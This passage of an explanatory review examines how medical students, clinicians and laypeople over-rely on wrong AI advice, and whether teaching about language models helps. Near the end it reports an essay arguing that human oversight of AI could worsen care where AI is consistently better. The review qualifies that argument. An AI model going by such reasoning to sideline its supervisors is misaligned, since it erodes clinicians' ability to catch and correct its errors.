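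The researchers also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty helps. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered the percentage students put on the right drug by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they didn't. The researchers present this difference as evidence that showing uncertainty backfires. But students who saw both probabilities and an explanation still put 11.6% on the right drug, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation with an explanation. When the AI was right, the group with probabilities did slightly worse, at 91.7% compared with 95.6%. Probabilities seem to have made students more cautious in general, and explanations seem to have removed some of that caution.

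### Students also reject right answers

Students may do better when asked to look for errors. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, showed final-year students at Imperial College London ten examination questions with GPT-3.5's answers, five of them wrong, and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. Of these students, 148 agreed to take part in the research. The median share who judged correctly was 61%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It fell to 56% when the researchers excluded students who gave vague or inaccurate reasons.

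Averaged across the questions, 71% of students rejected a wrong answer, but 43% also rejected a right one. Some of their success at finding errors may therefore have come from general suspicion, which the task probably encouraged. The response rate also fell from 98% on the first question to 59% on the last, and the students who kept going may have differed from those who stopped.

The students mostly relied on medical knowledge. Of the accurate reasons they gave, 62% mentioned a specific pathology test, 24% a blood marker and 14% a symptom. Of their responses about which earlier learning they had used, 46% referred to taught modules, 33% to outside resources such as question banks and 21% to the school's online materials. Students named pathology or interactive case-based teaching in 72% of their comments about which part of their medical training had helped most.

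These answers fit the idea that people rely mainly on medical knowledge to judge a model's medical claims. They can't show that pathology teaching works better than teaching about AI, because the students reported their own impressions and the questions steered them towards their medical courses. Waldock and colleagues also ran the session about eight weeks before final examinations, so the students might have done better after more revision.

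Students may also make little use of AI advice in an ordinary class. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations between 182 university students and ChatGPT during quizzes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. The students relied little on the AI overall, and many could not use it effectively for learning. Those who started out using it in an unhelpful way often continued to do so on later questions.

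The quizzes took place in autumn 2023, when many students had little experience with ChatGPT, so students may rely on it more now. Low reliance is not always a mistake, because an AI's advice may be wrong. But Waldock's students also rejected right answers, which is a reason for experiments to count under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

### How far expertise protects

If readers judge answers by what they already know, doctors should be harder to mislead than the public. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

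In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image-reading program suggested an answer, which was right for ten and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the suggestion and the program's confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images.

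Laypeople who saw the written explanation gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. Those who saw only the AI's suggestion gained 8.6 points and lost 14.6. The explanations rarely contained invented signs. For example, when the program mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Participants without medical training had no way of knowing that this is weak evidence of melanoma.

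The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph alone. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong suggestions did not significantly change their accuracy. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account of the study for MIT, says that clinicians "caught AI errors".

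The physicians' low starting accuracy makes that conclusion less certain. Their accuracy could fall by at most about 11 points, while the laypeople had started at 69.7%. The physicians' accuracy may have stayed the same with wrong advice because they rejected it, or because most of them would have given a wrong diagnosis without it.

To allow for the difference in difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, although the true difference could be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 points. A student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but named another wrong disease would also count as deferential. The result is therefore fair evidence that physicians are more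 likely to reach the right diagnosis when the AI is wrong, but weaker evidence that they are less inclined to defer to it.

Physicians lost some of this advantage when they saw the AI's answer first. With written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher among physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before making a diagnosis than among those who diagnosed first. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, but the researchers still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

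Other experiments have found that wrong advice does mislead qualified clinicians. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. Advice with explanations from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. According to the University of Michigan, the explanations plainly showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they did not help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

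In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI advice and different kinds of explanation. The explanations helped when they and the advice were both right or both wrong. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was largely correct, participants tended to agree with the advice. A reader who checks only whether an explanation's statements are true could therefore still accept a false conclusion.

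Readers who know more also have more right answers to give up. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, explanations of wrong advice lowered scores by 12.4 points among the more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves. Less competent but overconfident students gained a net 9.9 points from explanations, partly because they had fewer right answers to lose. Expertise seems to protect people best when they have already reached a firm view of the case, so a good doctor who is reasonably unsure may still be persuaded by wrong advice.

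### Who checks an answer

Readers who don't know the answer can still look it up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages each participant visited.

Some participants checked every answer, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on properties of the answer. This is inefficient because people who habitually check spend time on correct answers, and people who trust by default miss errors. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style, with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!".

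Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web searching was not. Web searching may not have helped because the researchers had used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A clinician who looks up a dose in official prescribing information should be less likely to be misled.

Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI and chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But these participants may also have been better at finding information, which could explain their greater accuracy.

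Yazan and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues that used medical questions. Participants with access to AI checked other sources less. Searching the web reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but accuracy was still lower than among people who had no AI.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with a model whose answers contained planted errors. The tasks were to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. Participants who kept the errors out of their work tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who let more errors through tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and return to the model repeatedly.

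Some participants hesitated over a false statement, asked the model about it and then accepted it anyway. A follow-up question had helped a cardiologist in the AMIE trial, but asking the same model isn't an independent check. The habits in this study may also reflect other causes, such as weak knowledge or a wish to finish quickly, so teaching people to edit pasted text might not help them notice errors.

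Just asking physicians to assess an AI's reliability may not help either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, one group of physicians had to judge whether the AI's list of possible diagnoses included the right one. They were no more accurate than physicians who skipped this step, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. They received no warning or other material that could have shown them they were trusting it too much.

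Individuals can also differ widely from the average. *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking* (2023) describes drug dispensers in Tanzania who used an AI tool. One dispenser never changed an answer to match the AI's, while another did so 80% of the time, so a single warning would be unlikely to suit both.

Checking is more likely to succeed when the error is easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), participants saw explanations of an AI's route through a maze. They relied less on the wrong answer when the explanation highlighted where the route crossed a wall. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations of how a system had reached its advice about a car made people more likely to follow correct advice but no better at telling correct from incorrect advice. The paper suggests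 this was because the explanations offered no further evidence about the car itself.

In medicine, the equivalent of the highlighted wall might be a link to the exact line in a patient's chart that a claim relies on. A fluent paragraph explaining why the diagnosis makes sense gives a reader much less to check.

### Whether an error stays with the student

Teng and colleagues tested students with the explanations in front of them. An AI tutor's false statement harms learning only if the student still believes it after the conversation ends. To test for this harm, an experiment has to test students again without the AI.

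Vicente (2025) used this design with 86 medical students, who classified simulated tissue samples for a fictitious disease. One group received advice from a simulated AI that made systematic errors on one type of sample and was accurate on the rest, while the other group worked without advice. Both groups then classified new samples unaided, including some ambiguous ones. If the advised students repeat the AI's error at this stage, they have learned it. Because the disease was invented, no student started with an advantage, but students also lacked medical knowledge that might have helped them resist the AI's errors. The effect could therefore be weaker for a real disease that students have already studied.

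The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses Teng's trial alongside a study by Xin and colleagues, which measured different outcomes. Xin's team followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of clinical rotations. Supervised by senior clinicians, the students used decision-support tools in patients' records and software that interprets images. Those who engaged more with the tools later reported higher AI literacy, which in turn was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. The benefit was smaller for students with limited AI experience.

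Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and active work on real cases may explain why these results look so much better than Teng's. This is plausible because a senior doctor can correct a false statement before the student relies on it. But the two studies hardly conflict, since Xin's group asked students to rate their own abilities and did not test whether they could recognise a wrong answer. Higher self-ratings are weak evidence of better judgement, because Teng's students also felt more confident after seeing explanations, even false ones.

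AI may affect clinicians' confidence more than their decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but the category they assigned changed in only 9.7%. No group did a second reading without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from looking twice. If the AI had a similar effect on wrong readings, trainees could become surer of their mistakes.

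### What planted errors can show about ordinary work

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence of cause and effect. If similar students see different explanations and one group does much worse, the explanations are the likely reason. The size of the effect in a clinic is harder to predict, because researchers choose how often the AI is wrong and how convincing its errors are.

Every explanation in the misleading arm of Teng's trial was false. Waldock's students saw wrong answers half the time, and the laypeople in the dermatology study saw them one time in six. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency trauma care, describes the compromise in choosing an error rate. Its designers wanted enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system.

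Experiments could overstate or understate how many errors clinicians catch in practice. People may be less watchful when errors are rare, and a doctor who has read 50 accurate drafts in a row has less reason to examine the next one than a participant who has just found two errors in four answers. But a doctor can often open the chart, repeat a test or question the patient, while a participant reading a vignette has only the text.

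Results are easier to apply to other settings when they are reported separately for right and wrong advice. If an AI aid raises accuracy by G points when its advice is right and lowers it by L points when its advice is wrong, the aid improves average accuracy when its advice is right in more than L/(G + L) of cases.

| Experiment and comparison | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
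|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues: explained advice against unexplained advice | 6.3 points | 4.9 points | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues: laypeople with explained advice against no AI | 13.4 points | 21.1 points | 61% |
| Teng and colleagues: explanations against none | 2 points | 12 points | 86% |

The last figure is very uncertain, because the 2-point gain was not statistically significant. If the true gain is zero, no level of accuracy would make the explanations worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that people would respond the same way to a more accurate AI. It treats all errors as equally serious, so a tool could pass this test and still be unsafe if its rare errors were fatal.

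Studies of naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones avoid some of these problems. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced residents diagnosed fractures with and without software that reads X-rays. The software led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. It marks fractures without explaining them, so these proportions might differ for a language model that gives fluent explanations.

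## The argument that users need to know how the models work

In the experiments, many readers followed wrong answers, and Yazan and colleagues found that people's existing attitudes mainly determined whether they checked. Many authors think that people would choose better what to check if they knew how language models work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model's errors look like its correct answers.
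2. Errors are more likely in some tasks than in others, and the output doesn't show which.
3. Nobody can check everything, so a person has to decide what to check.
4. People make that decision better if they know how the model works.

The conclusion is that clinicians and students need this knowledge.

Misleading explanations made students in Teng's study about as confident as correct ones did, which is good evidence that errors look like correct answers. The risk of hallucination also varies widely between tasks. Several recent models produced no hallucinations in the stroke test, but others invented entries when they transcribed prescriptions.

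Checking everything a model writes is impractical. The consultation notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences. If a doctor took 20 seconds to compare each sentence with the transcript, one note would take nearly ten minutes, and 20 notes would take more than three hours.

The claim that knowledge improves the decision has much less support. The conclusion also holds only if nothing easier to teach would work as well, an assumption its supporters rarely state. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that the knowledge is useful, not that people need it.

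### Who makes the argument

Rick Rejeleene and Neil Mehta of the Cleveland Clinic make a modest version of the argument in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*. They write that doctors "need to know a little bit about AI" to judge when to rely on an answer and when to doubt it. They connect each part of the mechanism to a possible clinical mistake. For example, a model trained mainly on data from specialist hospitals might associate calf pain with pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and suggest it for a young, active patient who has plainly strained a muscle. A doctor who knew about the training data would have a reason to discount the suggestion. These examples are illustrations, and Rejeleene and Mehta did not test whether readers of their article make better decisions.

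In *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, Dimitri Roustan and François Bastardot, who work at hospitals in Brussels and Lausanne, recommend that users find out who made a model, what text it learned from and how recent that text is. Users should then test the model on standard cases, regenerating each answer several times to see how much it varies. They also recommend that hospitals collect reports of errors, so that staff learn which topics tend to produce them. Institutions are better placed to do much of this, because a single doctor is unlikely to have the time.

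The guide wrongly states that a model generates each token by considering the previous one rather than the whole sequence. Each token depends on all the text so far, up to a limit on length. A reader who believed the guide might conclude that a model can't use an allergy mentioned three paragraphs earlier. The model can, although it may still get the allergy wrong. If a guide written for clinicians contains such a mistake, it may be hard to teach large numbers of people accurately how models work.

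Takahashi (2025) goes furthest, arguing in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* that physicians should understand how language models work, how developers train and evaluate them, and why a model's accuracy can fall when patients or practices change. Takahashi wants physicians to know these systems as well as they know more traditional medical tools, but acknowledges that one obstacle is companies' secrecy about the details of their training data.

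Part of Takahashi's argument is about physicians' power over the software they use. Most US physicians are now employees, so hospitals often choose that software for them. Physicians who understand how it works can question vendors, advise regulators and give evidence in court. These benefits could justify teaching physicians how the models work even if it didn't help them notice hallucinations.

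According to Stanford Medicine (2025), a report from a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA* similarly envisages that future clinicians will have to understand how algorithms work, and suggests that AI literacy will soon be as fundamental as anatomy or pharmacology.

Cao (2026), in *From Agents to Governance*, asks much less of most staff. The proposal, from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, has three tiers:

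| Tier | For whom | Examples of what they should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | All clinical staff | Write a clear prompt, check an output, protect patients' data, tell patients when AI is in use |
| Intermediate | "Superusers" who support colleagues | Interpret a tool's error rates and look for differences between groups of patients |
| Advanced | Clinicians in leadership roles | Write hospital policy, oversee updates, withdraw a tool whose accuracy has dropped |

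The foundational tier requires practical tasks rather than explanations. In one sample assessment, learners find and correct an invented reference or dose by comparing a draft with laboratory data and trusted guidelines. A nurse could pass it without knowing what a token is. Cao limits the more demanding tiers to small groups, partly to avoid overloading the workforce, and acknowledges that the framework still needs testing in several centres.

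Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, also proposes three tiers, but these are tasks for institutions: measure people's AI literacy, teach it, and require it before introducing new systems. The paper suggests that gaps in literacy may have contributed to well-known failures, such as the wide use of a sepsis alert that performed poorly. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou calls this a hypothesis because the available evidence can't establish what caused the failures.

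### What the knowledge could tell a reader

Authors on all sides agree that readers should check important claims. Knowing how the models work is supposed to help readers decide which claims to check and how.

| Situation | Fact about models | Practical inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Models are less reliable on facts that seldom appear in their training text. | Look up the dose of a rarely used drug, even if the same model is usually right about common ones. |
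| Citations | A model can write a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist, or attach a real paper to a claim it doesn't support. | Open the paper and find the passage that supports the claim. |
| A false premise in the question | Models tend to build on what the user has written. | Check the findings before entering them, and don't treat a fluent discussion of a test as evidence that the test exists. |
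| Long charts | A model may draw on only part of a long record. | Look in the chart for anything that would be dangerous to miss, such as an allergy or an anticoagulant. |
| Confident tone | The same process produces right and wrong sentences, and training can reward confident wording. | Ignore the tone when deciding what to check. |
| A model asked to check itself | The check may repeat the mistake, because it relies on the same weights. | Treat disagreement as a warning, but don't treat agreement as confirmation. |

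Most people would check a surprising claim without any knowledge of AI, but they might not realise that an ordinary-looking dose needs checking when the drug is obscure. Long conversations are also an easily overlooked risk. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, point out that a chat window doesn't directly show how much text the model is handling, and that a build-up of messages can confuse it. Starting a new conversation for each patient therefore seems sensible.

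Automatic checks can help, which qualifies the advice about self-checking. Heydari and Sadat Alavi describe a study by Qian and colleagues of AI support for students, in which using a language model as a judge reportedly reduced hallucinations by 70%. The study also identified four types of bias in such judges. An automatic check may therefore be worth running, but passing it doesn't make a claim safe to act on.

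Facts about how models behave can also go out of date, as they did when search made invented references less common. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* warns that models can mishandle negation, for example by reading "denies fever" in a patient's note as evidence of fever and suggesting pneumonia. The warning was reasonable, but only tests of current models can show how much it still matters.

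A little knowledge can also lead people to reject good answers. Someone who learns that models "only predict the next word" might conclude that models can't plan a sentence ahead, though Anthropic's rhyming experiment showed that they can. Teaching has to cover what models do well, or it may lead people to rely on them too little.

### How much to check, and where

A calculation shows why the riskiness of a task matters. Suppose a reader catches 60% of false statements and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. The table shows this reader's results on 1,000 statements from each of two tasks.

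| | Safer task: 2% false | Riskier task: 20% false |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 20 | 200 |
| False statements accepted | 8 | 80 |
| True statements accepted | 931 | 760 |
| Share of accepted statements that are false | 0.9% | 9.5% |

The reader is equally skilled in both tasks, but a statement they accept from the riskier one is about 11 times as likely to be false. Someone who doesn't know which task is riskier will probably trust statements from both equally.

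Suppose the reader has time to look up 420 of the 1,779 statements they accepted, and that looking up a statement always reveals whether it is true. They would find about 21 of the 88 remaining errors if they chose statements at random, and about 40 if they chose only from the riskier task. Knowing which task is riskier nearly doubles the number of errors they find, even though they are no better at recognising an error.

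Even then, about 380 of the 420 look-ups would confirm true statements. A reader who knows the task can decide how much to check but can't tell from that knowledge which sentence is wrong.

The calculation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that readers catch the same share of false statements in both tasks. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns in a brief that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely makes errors. If readers caught only 30% of false statements in the safer task, 1.5% of what they accepted would be false. Readers may also do worse in the riskier task if it involves rare diseases they know little about. If they caught only 40% of false statements there, the false share of what they accepted would rise from 9.5% to 13.6%.

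### Medical knowledge as the real safeguard

Some evidence suggests that people mainly need to know more medicine. A student can fully understand sampling and still not know that 500 mg is the wrong dose. When Waldock's students identified wrong answers, they mostly gave clinical reasons.

A pharmacy study by Li and colleagues, which Heydari and Sadat Alavi include in their review, supports the same conclusion. Six of eight AI systems missed contraindications, and only one flagged a diagnosis that didn't fit the patient's sex. A pharmacist could catch both errors without knowing anything about AI.

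Users need medical knowledge even to decide what counts as an error. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* gives the example of a model that recommends a cephalosporin for a patient with a mild penicillin allergy, although the guideline it retrieved suggests levofloxacin. Many allergy specialists consider cephalosporins acceptable after a mild reaction to penicillin, so some might defend the model's answer. If teaching time is short, an extra hour of pharmacology could prevent more harm than an hour on neural networks.

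People often consult a model because they don't know the answer. A family doctor who prescribes amoxicillin every day has little reason to ask about its dose, but may well ask about the dose of a drug for a rare enzyme deficiency. The doctor probably knows little about that drug, and the model's training text probably contains little about it too. A doctor who knows this has a reason to look up the dose even when the model's answer seems plausible.

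Khanna and colleagues' results also show that medical knowledge is not always enough, since explanations of wrong advice misled competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves. Medical knowledge mainly helps readers catch a larger share of errors, while knowing how models work helps them decide where to look. A medical school would be unwise to cut much medical teaching to make room for teaching about models.

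### Teaching habits without the theory

People can follow a safe procedure without knowing why it works. Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe an imaginary resident who uses a model to write a discharge summary. The model lists a medicine as continued although the doctors had stopped it. The resident skims the summary and signs it, the patient's family doctor continues the drug, and the patient is readmitted to hospital. A rule to compare every medicine list with the chart would have prevented this, even if the resident didn't know how the model produced the mistake.

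In another of their examples, a junior doctor asks a model about a patient with unusual chest pain. The model ranks muscle pain and anxiety highest, so the doctor delays a blood test for heart damage and misses a heart attack. A useful habit here would be to write down a diagnosis and plan before consulting the model. Xu and colleagues' experiment with physicians gives some support for that habit, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

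Rules like these are easier to teach and test than theory. A hospital could print the right-hand column of the table of inferences on a card without the explanations. If people's attitudes mainly determine whether they check a model's answers, knowing the theory may not change their behaviour anyway.

One reply is that a rule covers only the situations its writer foresaw. "Make sure the reference exists" was good advice for early chatbots, but following it won't reveal that a real paper doesn't support the claim it's cited for. Someone who knows how a model produces references might notice this problem before anyone updates the rule. Clinicians who know the reason for a rule may also be more willing to follow it when they're busy.

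These replies are plausible but need testing. In a fair trial, researchers would teach one group the rules alone and another group the rules and the theory behind them, then test both on a kind of error that neither had seen. If the second group did no better, it would be enough for a few specialists to know the theory and keep everyone else's rules up to date. That possibility is the most serious challenge to the argument, because the knowledge could be valuable without every user needing it.

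### Leaving safety to developers, hospitals and regulators

Other critics think that safety shouldn't depend on individual vigilance. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Knowing how the tool works wouldn't remove this dilemma.

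US and European regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who already have little time or attention to spare. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, calls the burden on physicians "almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). According to HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues describes oversight that is reduced to cursory approvals under time pressure and becomes "symbolic rather than substantive".

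The calculation above supports these critics. If a developer cut the error rate in the riskier task from 20% to 10%, the share of accepted statements that were false would fall from 9.5% to 4.5%. Training the reader would achieve the same result only if they learned to catch about 82% of false statements instead of 60%. The developer makes the improvement once for everybody, while each reader would need separate training. A hospital could also make changes for all its staff, such as adding the cautionary prompt that made GPT-5 much less likely to accept invented details.

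*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026, questions whether doctors should supervise such systems at all. According to Medical Economics, the essay cites evidence that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms humans and AI together. Oversight could then make care worse. For example, the reader in the safer task rejects 49 true statements to catch 12 false ones, which does more harm than good if wrongly rejecting good advice is as harmful as accepting bad advice.

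That conclusion applies only where AI is consistently better, which is a hard condition to meet. On KlinikeBench, even the best model diagnosed accurately but usually left out something the case required, so a system that is excellent at one part of care can still need supervision in the rest.

Defenders of oversight accept that knowledge isn't enough. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who list four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A well-informed doctor with 30 seconds per note meets only the first. AHRQ PSNet's *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), a summary of an earlier *JAMA* commentary, proposes designing systems that support human attention instead of just relying on it. Tzortzatou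 Nanopoulou also concedes that training may fail without safeguards that work even when the clinician using the system isn't alert.

Institutions also need people who understand the systems, because somebody at the hospital has to question a vendor's accuracy figures, choose the prompt and notice when an update makes the tool worse. This is a strong reason to train the people who buy and monitor AI, as in Cao's upper tiers, but it doesn't show that every doctor needs the same training.

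When students and patients use public chatbots at home, no hospital screens the answers. Developers can make the model safer, but users still have to decide whether to trust its answers. The case for teaching users directly is therefore strongest for students, whose clinical knowledge is also still incomplete.

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a relaxed version, in force since 27 July 2026, requires measures that support AI literacy. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. A hospital could therefore meet the obligation with training on how to check AI output, how models work, or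 both.

### The evidence behind the recommendation

Many publications that recommend AI literacy are reviews or opinion pieces. Heydari and Sadat Alavi searched four databases for work on medical hallucinations published through July 2026. Of the 21 sources in their November 2026 review, five were empirical and 16 were reviews, concept papers or opinion. *The Clinicians' Guide* is one of the 16.

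None of the five empirical studies tested teaching. Three of them are the 2025 comparison of 11 models, the pharmacy study and Qian's work on AI support for students, which did not evaluate the system with its intended users. The other two tested retrieval. One found that a urology system gave better responses than the baseline model in 88.5% of cases and declined to answer a question about "Aadhises", a disease that doesn't exist. The five studies provide some evidence on how to improve models, but none on whether better-informed readers catch more errors.

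Heydari and Sadat Alavi still recommend that medical schools teach AI literacy throughout the curriculum rather than in single sessions. They say they did not use opinion sources to decide whether interventions work, so the recommendation reflects broad agreement among authors rather than measured results. In their quality ratings, 15 of the 16 non-empirical sources met every criterion. For an opinion piece, the criteria include whether the author has relevant expertise and argues logically, so a paper can meet all of them and still give advice that doesn't work.

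Research on AI and health literacy in general is also scarce. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou cites a systematic review that identified 1,296 potentially eligible studies but included only 18, five of which involved participants directly.

Both reviews may have missed relevant work. Heydari and Sadat Alavi's published search required a term such as "hallucination", "confabulation" or "fabricated citation", so it could miss a trial that taught students about automation bias if the report used none of those terms. Their introduction cites a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues on how well general practice trainees recognise AI hallucinations, but that study is not among the 21 studies.

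## Trials of teaching and warnings

If foundational AI knowledge protects people, those who have it should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Researchers can test this by teaching one group but not another, then giving both the same mixture of right and wrong answers. Few such trials exist, and two of the most relevant involved school pupils rather than clinicians.

### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

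In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 final-year pupils in Estonia to read one of two texts. Both texts introduced ChatGPT and its uses. The longer one also explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, showed screenshots of its hallucinations and gave tips for using it well. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one.

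The pupils then worked on eight mathematical puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer, which was wrong for four of the puzzles. The pupils could accept the answer or reject it and choose from four others.

| | Taught (19 pupils) | Untaught (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Overall, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Taught pupils rejected more right answers than untaught pupils, a statistically significant difference, but the groups did not differ significantly on wrong answers. Untaught pupils accepted right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with only about 14 points for taught pupils. The text seems to have made pupils more suspicious of ChatGPT without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

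The trial had only 36 pupils, so its estimates are imprecise. Based on the published averages and spreads, the text's true effect on pupils' acceptance of wrong answers could be anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful benefit.

It does show how easily people accept an error they could have spotted. One puzzle asked which of several objects was the heaviest. ChatGPT's working gave one of them a weight of −200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer. Pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times (32%), little better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Similarly, a doctor who doubts a dose suggested by a model still has to find the right one.

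Puppart and Aru consider why the text failed. Pupils given the text reported knowing more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew about them. They also spent no longer deciding whether to accept its answers. Pupils who took longer over wrong answers tended to reject more of them, but the same was true of right answers. Simply telling people to slow down might therefore lead them to reject more right answers, as the text did.

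Some earlier experiments had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. According to Puppart and Aru, earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust the way they trust a fluent chatbot.

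### A two-hour workshop with practice

A longer lesson had more encouraging results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. All were in grades 8 and 9 (typically ages 13 to 15) at one French school.

The workshop explained how language models generate text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. Pupils then practised in small groups. They received a goal and a prompt (the text a user types into the model), predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it and judged the result. If the answer wasn't good enough, they revised the prompt or asked another question.

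Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually one running GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts left out important information. The researchers printed the problems on paper so pupils couldn't paste them into the chatbot.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
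| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who attended the workshop were less willing to use poor prompts, while the difference for good prompts was small and not significant. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. But the workshop's effect on willingness to use prompts did not differ significantly between poor and good ones, so some of the change may have been a general reluctance to use the suggested prompts.

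The workshop may also have taught pupils how to improve a prompt. When untaught pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers tended to be worse, but this was not the case for taught pupils. Asking follow-up questions was associated with better answers only in the taught group. Perhaps taught pupils asked better questions, but the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they couldn't check.

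The French workshop lasted about 28 times as long as the Estonian pupils spent reading, which may be enough to explain its better results. Its pupils also repeatedly judged answers and tried to improve them. Someone who has only read that models make mistakes may still not know what to do with a particular answer.

The two studies also measured different things. Puppart and Aru counted wrong answers that pupils accepted. Clerc and colleagues mainly recorded how pupils used the chatbot, including whether they revised prompts and asked again, two habits practised in the workshop. A pupil can ask a sensible follow-up question and still believe a false reply. Clerc and colleagues say that neither the workshop nor their measures covered checking facts against outside sources, which clinicians often need to do with a dose or a reference.

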